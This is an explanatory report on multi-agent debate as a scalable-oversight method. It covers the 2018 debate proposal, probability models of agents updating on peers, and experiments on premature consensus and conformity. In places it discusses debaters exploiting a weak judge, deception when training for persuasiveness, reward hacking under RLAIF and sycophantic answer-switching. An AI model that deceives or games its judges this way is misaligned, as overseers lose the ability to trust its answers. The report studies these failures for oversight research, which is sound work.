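# Multi-Agent Debate for Scalable Oversight: Premature Consensus, Assigned Roles and Results Across Domains

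## What multi-agent debate is and how it is meant to help supervise AI

Multi-agent debate is any procedure in which two or more language models exchange arguments about a question to produce a final answer. Some researchers use it to get better answers than a single model gives. Others want to use it to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check unaided, a problem called scalable oversight. The oversight proposal dates from 2018 and the answer-improving method from 2023, and the two have less in common than their shared name suggests. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition. Some researchers require the models to reach a common answer, some do not, and some put a judge in charge.

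### One question, two debates

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its method with a problem about a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, and the model must find the total number of gems. There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the total is 595. One copy of a language model gives this answer. Another copy writes the wrong expression for the emeralds, tries some values, and settles on 40 rubies and a total of 225 gems.

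Each copy is then shown the other's full solution and asked for an updated answer. The mistaken copy now accepts that there are 140 rubies, but it wrongly subtracts 35 from the emeralds and reports 560. The other copy stays at 595. After one more exchange, both copies answer 595. In this form of debate, called consensus-seeking, the agents revise their answers after reading their peers' solutions, and the group's agreed or most common answer stands. Nobody outside the group weighs the arguments. Du and colleagues mostly use three copies and two rounds of debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) describes a version in which a majority vote over the last round's answers settles any question with a definite answer. A third copy helps here because two copies answering 560 and 595 would tie.

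The older proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), instead describes a game for two AI agents and a judge. Both agents see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. In this competitive debate, each agent tries to persuade the judge to accept its own side.

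Suppose the two copies debate under these rules before a judge who cannot solve the word problem but can subtract. The debater for 595 can point out, without explaining the whole solution, that 225 depends on there being 40 rubies, but 175 minus 35 is 140. The opponent must then defend a false subtraction or abandon its case, and the judge has only one line of arithmetic to check. The verdict then serves as a reward for training the debaters. Irving and colleagues note that after training, a user can skip the debate and take the answer that a model states at the start.

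### Why a weak judge might be enough

The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, a debater that lies to the judge will usually lose to an equally capable opponent, so training a model against copies of itself should push it toward honest statements.

Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater replies that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time. The second debater answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. Because the judge's opinion may be wrong at any point, the debate continues until one side has no further reply that it expects to change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels ready to decide sooner. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead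 of listing every consideration about beaches and weather, and competition gives each of them a reason to steer toward the point that decides the question.

Irving and colleagues make the idea more exact with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. Replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone on a question q, H can answer the problems in the class P. If a single agent supplies a solution x for H to check, the condition for a "yes" becomes ∃x H(q, x) = 1: some solution passes the check. That gives the larger class NP. Now let an opponent reply with y. The condition becomes

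∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

or in words, the first agent has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all." When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate between perfect players covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a very large number, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob names a half with a false count. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob names a false part, and they continue until only one number is left. This takes only about n rounds for a range of 2ⁿ numbers. The judge does some addition and subtraction and checks whether one number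 is prime, although the full count could be far more than the judge could do alone.

The original debate framework's result assumes perfect players. Real debaters may not be able to play that well, since the honest side might have to simulate an exponential number of steps to defend the truth. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes that requirement with protocols in which an honest strategy succeeds in a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent that can use exponentially many. It also extends the approach to AI systems that behave partly at random.

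The human judge poses a harder problem, and Irving and colleagues list several concerns. People tend to accept arguments that fit what they already believe. Many sound judgments combine several lines of evidence, while a debate pursues one. Some arguments depend on concepts the judge does not have. They also concede that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds much like training it to deceive. They answer that the opponent benefits from exposing a deception, but this only helps if the judge recognizes the exposure. Winning through the judge's errors rather than a correct case is called judge exploitation, or judge hacking in some papers. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that whether lying is harder than refuting a lie is an empirical question for each setting.

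### The parts of a protocol

The designer of a competitive or consensus-seeking debate still has to decide most of the procedure: who answers first, what each participant sees, how many rounds there are, who plays which role, when the exchange stops, and whether a vote or a judge settles the outcome. Motger and colleagues classified 151 designs by choices like these. Agents speak simultaneously in 47% of the designs and take turns in 42%. Every agent can communicate with every other in about 72%. The group makes the final decision in 52%, and a judge makes it in 39%.

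These choices, such as speaking order, are easy to overlook, and papers often leave some of them unstated. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), both debaters write at the same time because earlier work suggested that a judge may favor whoever speaks second.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually complete specification of a debate protocol. Its main setup uses skilled human debaters as stand-ins for future AI systems. The questions are about short stories that only the debaters have read, so they know more than the judge. The table compares this protocol with the one from Du and colleagues.

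| Part of the protocol | Competitive debate about a hidden story | Consensus-seeking debate among model copies |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers first | Both debaters write opening statements at the same time | All agents answer independently |
| Who sees what | Debaters see the whole story; the judge sees their arguments and short verified quotations | Each agent sees the other agents' latest solutions |
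| Rounds and stopping rule | The judge decides when to stop and pays a small score penalty for each extra round | A number fixed in advance, usually two |
| Roles | Two opponents and a judge | Equal agents, normally with identical instructions |
| Final decision | The judge's probabilities for the two answers | The common answer or a majority vote |

In the hidden-story protocol, Michael and colleagues assign each debater an answer to defend, whether or not the debater would have chosen it. In the 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues instead intended debaters to pick their own answers, even the same one, so that nobody would have to lie. Assigning answers is convenient in an experiment because it guarantees a disagreement for the judge to resolve, but it also requires one side to argue for something false.

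Giving the debaters unequal roles can avoid this problem. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer produces a solution and argues for it, and a critic may agree or disagree. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct.

### What debate has to beat

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The problem already affects ordinary training from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model to earn high ratings. Michael and colleagues argue that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this process teaches a model to sound truthful. To study the problem before AI systems broadly surpass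 people, Bowman and colleagues propose tasks that specialists can do but that unaided non-specialists and current models cannot. Researchers can then use the specialists' answers to check whether a non-specialist with AI help reached the right result.

Competitive debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer, no opponent replies, and the judge decides whether to accept it. Michael and colleagues devised the original version, in which the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. They meant it as a worst case of training from human feedback, where one person cannot check the claims of one unreliable expert. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to everyday use, where a person often has to accept or reject a single model's answer.

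Consultancy can be too easy to beat. Elasky and colleagues object that a consultant is artificially weak when forced to defend an answer it would not have given, and they prefer open consultancy, in which the model argues for its own solution. The judge might also have scored just as well without help, using only what it already knew. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore includes direct question-answering, in which the judge answers alone. Carro and colleagues instead record what each judge believes before the debate begins.

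Consensus-seeking debate competes with a different method, majority voting, which takes the most common of several independent answers. When all the answers come from one model, the method is called self-consistency, introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The model works through the problem several times with some randomness, and the method selects the most frequent final answer, whatever reasoning led to it. If most attempts at the gem problem arrive at 595, the vote gives the right total without any copy of the model reading another's work.

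A fair test must also give both methods the same resources, a condition known as matched compute. Three agents that answer in each of three rounds produce nine answers, so Ferreira and colleagues compare them with a vote over nine independent samples. This match is incomplete because debating agents reread one another's solutions in every round, while each independent sample is generated from the question alone. In Ferreira and colleagues' runs, the two methods produced about the same amount of text, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) once reading was counted. Claims of matched compute are therefore hard to interpret unless researchers state which quantity they held equal.

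### Three measures of success

Papers on debate use "accuracy" or "improvement" to mean at least three different things. The first is how often the group's answer, either the one the agents agree on or their most common one, is correct. The second is how often the judge's verdict favors the correct answer or correctly labels a proposed solution. The third is how well the model answers new questions after training, without a debate. On the gem problem, these would be a group that ends at 595, a judge who sides with 595, and a trained model that solves the next such problem alone.

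Success on one measure does not guarantee success on another. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) concerns trained debaters, but the improvement named in its title is in the judge's accuracy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, separately measure how often the trained model's solutions are correct, how much reward the model receives, and how accurate the judge's verdicts are. If reward rises while correctness falls, the model is learning to exploit the judge.

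The kind of error a judge makes also matters. Elasky and colleagues observe that accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. Two judges with the same accuracy could therefore train quite different models.

### The open questions

The gem debate ended well because the correct copy kept its answer and the mistaken one changed. The rules did not ensure this. The correct copy could have switched after reading a confident argument for 225, and the two would still have agreed. Premature consensus is agreement reached before the agents have weighed the available evidence, so that a correct minority answer is lost. Language models fall into it readily, which matters for oversight as well as accuracy because a supervisor who sees only the final agreement cannot tell whether argument or imitation produced it.

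Assigning debaters positions or unequal roles builds disagreement into the debate, but the other effects are disputed. These designs may expose hidden errors, or they may give the judge a persuasive argument for a false answer. It is also unclear which kinds of task any of them help with. Researchers can check answers in mathematics and code against known results or tests, but much of the work people most want to supervise, such as open-ended research or summarizing a long document, has no answer key.

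## A mathematical model of agents that update on one another's answers

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, describe consensus-seeking debate with a probability model. Their main result is that, under certain conditions, exchanging answers does not change, on average, each agent's chance of being right. They conclude that when a debating group outperforms a single model, nearly all of the gain comes from the vote. In most of their benchmark tests, voting without debate did about as well as debate.

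### Beliefs, answers and counts

Suppose a question has K possible answers. Each agent holds a positive weight for every answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. If K = 2, an agent with weight 2 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one has a belief of 2/3 in the right answer. Weights of 20 and 10 would express the same belief, but new evidence would shift it less.

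An agent produces an answer in two steps. It first draws a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer, from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of numbers that add up to 1. The agent's weights determine the shape of this distribution. The agent then draws one answer using those probabilities. The first step represents the agent's uncertainty, and the second represents the randomness with which language models generate text. Over both steps, the chance that an agent gives a particular answer equals its belief in that answer.

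In each round of debate, the agent counts the answers it saw in the previous round, including its own, and adds the counts to its weights:

new weight for answer k = old weight for answer k + number of agents that answered k.

This is the correct Bayesian update for someone who treats the answers as independent draws from one unknown distribution and wants to estimate that distribution. An agent that follows it learns how often the group gives each answer, and the rule gives true answers no more weight than false ones.

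### Why the expected belief stays the same

Let an agent's total weight be A and its belief in the right answer p, so that its weight for the right answer is pA. It now sees n answers. If the agents that gave them also have an average belief of p, the expected number of right answers among them is np. The agent's expected belief after the update is therefore

(pA + np) / (A + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, and the usual example is a gambler's money in a series of fair bets. A particular debate may raise or lower an agent's belief, but the average change is zero.

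The theorem requires that an agent's belief match the average belief of the agents it sees. This holds when all agents start with the same weights and see every answer, because they then make identical updates and continue to share the same belief. Choi and colleagues treat Du and colleagues' form of debate, in which several copies of one model all read one another's answers, as an example.

The theorem concerns a single agent's belief, whereas a vote combines several answers. Let N be the number of agents, and let Δ be the gap between the belief in the right answer and the belief in the most popular wrong one. If the right answer has the largest share of belief and N is greater than K/Δ², Choi and colleagues show that

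P(the vote is right) ≥ 1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²).

The bound approaches 1 as N grows, even if the right answer has only a small lead. With many options, the right answer's share can be well below half. However, if a wrong answer has the largest share, adding voters makes the group more likely to be wrong.

### Five agents and two answers

The following example was made for this report and is not from Choi and colleagues' paper. Five agents each hold weight 2 for the right answer and weight 1 for the only wrong one, so each has a 2/3 chance of answering correctly. The probability that at least three are right is 192/243, so an immediate majority vote succeeds about 79% of the time.

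Now let every agent see all five answers and update. The expected number of right answers is 10/3 and the total weight rises from 3 to 8, so the expected belief is (2 + 10/3)/8 = 2/3, as before. The actual belief depends on how many of the first answers were right:

| Right answers at first | Chance of this | Every agent's belief afterward | Chance that a new vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 25% | 10% |
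| 1 | 4.1% | 37.5% | 28% |
| 2 | 16.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 32.9% | 62.5% | 72% |
| 4 | 32.9% | 75% | 90% |
| 5 | 13.2% | 87.5% | 98% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the chances, is about 76%, three percentage points below the immediate vote. The errors in the agents' first answers were independent, so the immediate vote could partly cancel them. After the exchange, all five agents have the same belief, based on the same five answers. If two of those answers were wrong, both errors affect every agent's next vote.

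A second round lowers the vote's accuracy to about 75%. The chance that all five agents give the same answer rises from 14% before the debate to 20% after one round and 22% after two, although the average agent is no more accurate.

Debate can also improve the vote in this model. If each agent instead starts with weight 1 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, an immediate vote is right 21% of the time and a vote after one round 24%. The shared randomness now helps because it sometimes pulls the group away from a mistaken majority. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says Choi and colleagues proved that debate cannot surpass majority voting in expectation. That overstates the theorem, which proves that the average belief stays constant but not that the vote's accuracy does.

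The voting bound applies only to groups of more than K/Δ² agents, or 18 here, so it doesn't cover these five. For 100 agents, it guarantees 84% accuracy. Choi and colleagues give a second bound that holds for groups of any size when agents' beliefs are above one half. For these five agents, it guarantees 24% accuracy, far below the true 79%.

### How well the model fits

Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of five agents over five rounds, before any vote, and describe the results as essentially flat. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, stayed at 80% on professional medicine questions but fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. Llama3.1-8B, another small model, rose from 63% to 70% on arithmetic between the first two rounds. Choi and colleagues also ran a more direct check on formal logic, repeating the next round of a debate five times and comparing the average accuracy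 with the accuracy before that round. The two figures never differed by more than about 2 points.

How well the martingale fits also depends on the language model. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found that accuracy did not drift upward in debates between copies of Qwen2.5-3B, but rose across rounds with the newer Qwen3-4B. The martingale is therefore better understood as a baseline for what happens when agents only pool their answers.

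The model's largest simplification is that agents respond only to answers. In the gem problem, a correct solution showing that 175 minus 35 is 140 would add one count for 595, as would a bare "595" or a faulty argument that reached 595 by luck. Choi and colleagues suggest extending the model to open-ended text by replacing the counts with a measure of similarity between responses. That would still measure support for a view rather than the quality of the reasons for it. Zhu and colleagues, who use the same model, acknowledge that it reduces belief updates to counting and leaves out an answer's position in the prompt and any rethinking by the agent itself.

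Some recent models do not seem to count answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions. The models' final choices matched their initial ones in 92% to 97% of comparisons. For two open models, a peer's pushback changed the probability of the option they already held by only about 1 to 3 percentage points. The Dirichlet model would need very large starting weights to produce this result. The few changes of mind were concentrated among models that reported strongly agreeing with a peer's objection, which suggests that their assessment of the particular reply mattered. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment cannot show whether changes of mind favor the truth.

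The counting rule also treats each round's answers as new evidence, even though answers from the second round on partly reflect earlier ones that the agents have already counted. *Agreement and Statistical Efficiency in Bayesian Perception Models* (2022) shows that agents become overconfident when they make a related mistake, treating every message as a fresh draw from the original evidence.

### When agents differ

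Relaxing the assumption that agents start alike does not by itself make debate useful. If the agents that an agent sees have an average belief of m, its own expected change is

n(m − p) / (A + n).

An agent therefore moves toward its peers. Suppose one expert has a 90% belief in the right answer, four other agents have 50%, and each agent has a total weight of 10. After a round in which every agent sees every answer, the expert's expected belief falls to 79% and the others' rises to 53%, while the group's expected average stays at 58%. Choi and colleagues prove more generally that when all agents see one another and have equal total weights, the collective belief is a martingale even if the individual beliefs are not.

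Restricting which agents see each other's answers has a similar effect. In one of the paper's examples, three agents form a line, and only the middle one sees both of the others. Each starts with weight 1 for the right answer and 1 for everything else. If only the agent at one end answers correctly, the beliefs along the line, starting from that end, become 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4. The middle agent's belief is now above the average of the three, so the theorem no longer applies to it, and its expected belief falls in the next round. If only the agent at one end answers incorrectly, the middle agent's expected belief rises instead.

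In all these cases, agents trust every answer equally, so an expert's answer adds one count, like anyone else's. The group's average belief in the right answer can rise only if right answers have more influence than wrong ones.

Even then, debate beats an immediate vote only if the expected belief in the right answer rises enough to make up for the shared errors. Suppose that in the five-agent example each right answer adds 1.2 to an agent's weights and each wrong answer adds 1. The expected belief rises from 67% to 69% after one round, but a vote after that round is right 78.8% of the time, slightly less than the 79.0% for an immediate vote. If each right answer adds 1.5 instead, the expected belief reaches 72% and the vote is right 82% of the time.

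### The rival theorem

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion with a different model. They assume that behind each question x there is a set of possible interpretations, which they call latent concepts, and that agents are most likely to answer correctly under the true one. In the gem problem, the interpretations might be different readings of "twice as many emeralds as rubies." An agent cannot observe the true interpretation θ directly, so it infers it from the question and the responses z₁ to zₙ:

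P(θ | x, z₁, …, zₙ) ∝ P(θ) · P(x | θ) · P(z₁ | θ) · … · P(zₙ | θ).

The agent now weights each response by how well it fits each interpretation. Suppose a clear, correct solution is four times as likely under the correct interpretation as under the wrong one, while each of three muddled solutions is 1.5 times as likely under the wrong interpretation. The clear solution multiplies the odds of the correct interpretation by 4, and the three muddled ones together divide them by about 3.4, so the agent moves toward the correct interpretation even though three of the four responses are evidence against it. Under the counting rule, the same responses would add three to the count for the wrong interpretation and only one to the count for the correct one.

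Hu and colleagues also assume that the debate begins with a seed, meaning at least one response that fits the true interpretation better than any other. They derive from these assumptions that accuracy rises in every round and that the final result is more accurate than an initial majority vote.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two theorems are compatible. On its account, symmetric agents that all see one another's answers gain nothing on average from debate, but a correct seed breaks the symmetry and lets debate amplify the correct answer.

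The theorems differ because Hu and colleagues assume that agents can recognize a good response by its content, which gives right answers extra influence and makes belief in them drift upward. A seed alone does not explain the difference, because Choi and colleagues' agents often have one too. In the five-agent example, at least one agent answers correctly in all but 1 of every 243 debates. When exactly one does, the four wrong answers outnumber it, and every agent's belief in the right answer falls from 67% to 37.5%.

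The proof of the rival theorem also has gaps. It shows that adding a seed to a given set of responses raises belief in the truth, but the theorem requires every set with a seed to do better than every set without one, which does not follow. If a seed doubles the odds of the true interpretation and each of four misleading responses halves them, the odds fall to an eighth of their starting value, whereas five uninformative responses would leave them unchanged. In the comparison with voting, Hu and colleagues treat the initial vote's accuracy as the agents' average accuracy plus a minor discrepancy that becomes negligible in large groups. In the five-agent example, the agents' average accuracy is 67% and the vote's accuracy is 79%. The gap widens as the group grows, which is the advantage that Choi and colleagues' bound describes.

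Hu and colleagues also assume that responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed, but concede that this may fail if agents copy one another or share strong biases. Copies of one model are likely to share biases, and after the first round they have all read the same text. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025), which also uses latent concepts, notes that debate among agents with correlated responses can entrench a shared misconception.

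In Hu and colleagues' experiments, which used seven agents and up to ten rounds, debate beat the initial vote in 15 of 22 combinations of model and dataset, tied in one and lost in six. Debate improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's results on all six datasets, but Llama-3.1-8B scored 82% with voting and 74% with debate on a test of whether statements about sports are plausible. On a dataset of paired responses to be judged, most groups were unanimous after two rounds, with either all seven agents right or all seven wrong.

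### Giving correct answers more influence

Choi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to test three ways to favor correct answers. In the oracle version, an agent that gives the correct answer keeps it for the rest of the debate, while mistaken agents can still change theirs. After five rounds in which every agent read every other agent's answers, accuracy on formal logic was 68%, compared with 50% for ordinary debate. The best average over seven benchmarks was 84%, compared with 77% for a plain vote.

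This method requires knowing the correct answer in advance, and Choi and colleagues present it as an upper bound. Some of the improvement could also come from luck, without any agent learning from another. On a question with two options, an agent that guesses afresh in each round will probably pick the right one before long, and the oracle then keeps that answer.

The other two methods need no answer key because they use the majority's answer in place of the true one. In the "Conformist" version, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In the "Follower" version, an agent adopts the majority answer with 30% probability and otherwise generates a new one. The two methods averaged 74% to 76%, depending on the number of rounds and which agents could see each other's answers. This was better than ordinary debate, at 71% to 73%, but still below the plain vote.

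Much of that improvement came from recovering accuracy that debate had lost. On arithmetic, a vote on the initial answers reached 99%, while five rounds of ordinary debate reached 67% and the Follower version 90%. The five-agent example shows why copying the majority cannot beat the initial vote. An agent that always answers from its original belief is right 67% of the time. If it adopts the first majority's answer 30% of the time, it is right about 70% of the time, and if it always copies the majority, it only matches the vote's 79%.

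When the majority is wrong, both methods push correct agents toward the error, which makes premature consensus more likely. For a correct minority to prevail, agents need some sign of correctness other than popularity. Zhu and colleagues use stated confidence, and *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models to assess the debate for themselves. In both cases, the expected belief in the right answer rises only if the added signal tends to favor that answer.

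## How often debating agents give up correct answers, and why

Debating agents that hold a correct answer abandon it in almost 0% to 70% of rounds, depending on the model and the task. Some weak models follow a wrong majority almost as readily as a right one, much like the answer-counting agents in Choi and colleagues' model. Stronger models resist a wrong majority more often but still usually give in. Groups also lose correct answers for reasons largely unrelated to conformity, and some of the most striking conformity figures include agents that never changed their minds.

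### Ten copies of a small model

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested consensus-seeking debate in teams of ten copies of one model. It used three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B) and two sets of hard questions. GSM-Hard has school-level word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard has four-option questions on college mathematics, college physics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting.

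Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice. Before each revision, it read the other nine agents' latest answers, their stated confidence and a shortened version of their reasoning. The prompt included a warning that the other agents "may be wrong." The team's answer was the most common one after the third round.

Revising an answer can help even without input from other agents, so Bertalanič and Fortuna added two controls. In the self-correction control, ten agents had the same chances to revise but saw only their own previous answers. In the noise control, the agents read reasoning that other agents had written about unrelated problems. The table gives the percentage of questions that each method got right.

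| Questions and model | One agent, one attempt | Debate | Noise | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

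Debate raised Qwen's score on GSM-Hard from 26% to 59%, but self-correction raised it slightly more. Self-correction beat debate in all six comparisons, and reasoning about unrelated problems beat debate in five. Without these controls, the gain on GSM-Hard would have seemed to come from debate itself.

Most of these differences are less certain than the table suggests. Only Qwen's comparison on GSM-Hard used a large sample, of 1,017 problems. The other five used 100 questions, each run three times, and the paper's margins of error treat those runs as 300 separate questions. Neither of Llama's differences between debate and self-correction is statistically significant. Qwen's six-point deficit on MMLU-Hard disappeared when Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, and debate then scored 62% to self-correction's 60%. The results give good reason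 to doubt that debate helps these models, but they show a large harm only for Ministral on GSM-Hard.

### Three ways to lose a correct answer

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute debate's poor results to three failures: agents adopt the most common answer, their peers' reasoning misleads them, and the vote discards a correct answer that an agent produced.

The highest rate of adopting the most common answer was 85.5%, for Qwen on MMLU-Hard. The paper describes this rate as the probability that an agent abandons its own reasoning for the answer most common among its peers in the previous round. However, captions elsewhere in the paper define it as the share of all agents whose answer matches the common one, whether or not they changed. The noise control supports the captions' definition, because its rate on MMLU-Hard was about 25%, which is how often unrelated answers to four-option questions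 match by chance. An average of 87% of Qwen's agents already gave the same answer before reading anything from one another, so most of the 85.5% probably never switched.

Comparing debate with self-correction gives a better idea of how strongly peers influence agents to agree. By the third round on MMLU-Hard, 90% of Qwen agents gave the most common answer under debate, compared with 82% under self-correction. For Llama on GSM-Hard, the figures were 68% and 47%. Debate made these agents agree more but did not make their teams more accurate.

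With Ministral on GSM-Hard, 70.0% of agents that had a correct answer in one round had a wrong answer in the next, the highest rate among the six combinations. In the other five, the rate was between 7% and 21%. Extra text of any kind seems to have disrupted the Ministral agents' work, because the noise control also did much worse than self-correction. The agents were not simply following one another, since they agreed less under debate (42%) than under self-correction (55%).

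In many of the trials where these agents gave up a right answer, most of them had started with it. In 100 of Ministral's 300 trials on GSM-Hard, self-correction reached the right answer and debate did not. At least one debater had started with the right answer in 96 of those 100 trials, and a majority had in 56.

A limit on reply length can produce a similar-looking failure. In an earlier run on MMLU-Hard, Bertalanič and Fortuna allowed only 350 tokens per reply. Ministral's agents wrote longer replies after reading their peers, and by the final round 82% of replies hit the limit before giving a readable answer. Debate scored 41%, compared with 62% when the limit was 1,024 tokens. The GSM-Hard runs kept the shorter limit, but fewer than 1% of answers there were unreadable, too few to explain the 70% figure.

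Bertalanič and Fortuna measure how often the vote discards a correct answer by comparing the team's accuracy with how often at least one agent is right. The gap was again largest for Ministral on GSM-Hard, at 32.3 points. At least one agent had the right answer in the final round on 53.0% of problems, but the vote was right on only 20.7%.

The paper attributes these gaps to conformity and calls the rate at which agents adopt the common answer their strongest predictor, but its own figures suggest otherwise. Ministral's rate on GSM-Hard was the lowest of all, at 26.5%, yet its gap was the largest. On MMLU-Hard, the gaps were also wider when agents worked alone. Llama's, for example, was 42 points under self-correction and 24 under debate. When ten agents guess independently among four options, at least one will often be right, but no vote can reliably identify it.

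Debate's clearer drawback is that it left more groups with no correct answer. On MMLU-Hard, at least one Llama agent was right in the final round on 89% of questions under self-correction, but on only 69% under debate. Once the last correct agent has switched, a better voting rule cannot recover the correct answer, and neither can a supervisor who sees only the group's final answers.

The exchanges also corrected some mistakes. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen's agents abandoned 12.9% of their right answers and fixed 18.9% of their wrong ones. Because about 60% of the agents were right to begin with, 7.7% of all agents switched to a wrong answer and 7.6% switched to a right one, almost exactly the balance that the martingale result predicts. Bertalanič and Fortuna interpret the exchanges as a net benefit, but that interpretation compares the two rates without accounting for how many agents were right at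 the start.

### Fewer peers, higher costs and stronger models

Letting each agent see only two randomly chosen peers barely changed Qwen's accuracy. It scored 60% on GSM-Hard and 61% on MMLU-Hard, compared with 59% and 61% when agents saw all nine. Agents still matched the common answer at high rates, 69% and 77%, and Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that conformity sets in after very little exposure. The agreement figures suggest a weaker effect. On MMLU-Hard, agents that saw two peers agreed no more than agents that worked alone. On GSM-Hard, agreement was 78%, about halfway between the 73% under self-correction and the 84% with nine peers.

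Debate costs less when each agent sees fewer peers, because the agents process fewer tokens. Full debate used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction (the paper's abstract gives the lower end as 2.1), mostly because the agents had to read one another's work. On GSM-Hard, the team of Qwen agents wrote about 2,400 tokens per problem under either method, but read 15,800 under debate and 3,100 under self-correction. Reducing the number of peers each agent could see from nine to two cut the total from 18,240 to 8,251 tokens per problem.

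A single agent that could check its work sometimes scored higher than a debating team while using far fewer tokens. On MMLU-Hard, one Qwen agent scored 67% with 619 tokens, while the team scored 61% with 17,401. On GSM-Hard, however, the single agent scored 44%, compared with the team's 59%.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also ran smaller tests on two stronger models. On 100 GSM-Hard problems, a team of Qwen2.5-32B agents scored 59% with debate and 63% with self-correction. About 95% of the debaters matched the common answer, which Bertalanič and Fortuna take as a sign that larger models conform more. Yet none of the agents that were right after the second round switched to a wrong answer in the third, by which time the group had already settled.

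The other model, Qwen3-8B, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its agents changed only 2% to 6% of their answers in each round. On 100 MMLU-Hard questions, debate raised the team's score from 86% to 90%, while self-correction reached 87%. The sample is small, but debate's failure with older 7–8B models does not extend to every model of that size.

### What the disagreement collapse rate counts

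On many questions, all the agents start with the right answer or none does, so there is nothing for a debate to resolve. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) therefore concentrates on questions where the agents initially disagree and at least one is correct. Its disagreement collapse rate is the share of these questions on which the debate does not end with every agent correct. If 100 debates start this way and 38 end with every agent correct, the rate is 62%.

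Yao and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B over five rounds of debate on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday situations. The table shows the results for copies of one model debating without a judge.

| Model and questions | Accuracy of one agent | Two agents: accuracy | Two agents: collapse rate | Three agents: accuracy | Three agents: collapse rate |
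|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 66.5% | 66.6% | 63% | 72.1% | 32% |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro | 62.9% | 62.0% | 62% | 65.2% | 37% |
| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 85.5% | 83.6% | 82% | 85.6% | 43% |
| Llama, CommonsenseQA | 85.0% | 83.7% | 86% | 84.5% | 49% |

Adding a third agent cut the collapse rate by 40% to 50%. Yao and colleagues infer that larger groups resist sycophancy better, but the starting positions may explain much of the difference. When only one of two agents is correct, the debate always starts evenly split, but a debate among three may start with two correct agents and one mistaken one, and following the majority then leads to the right answer.

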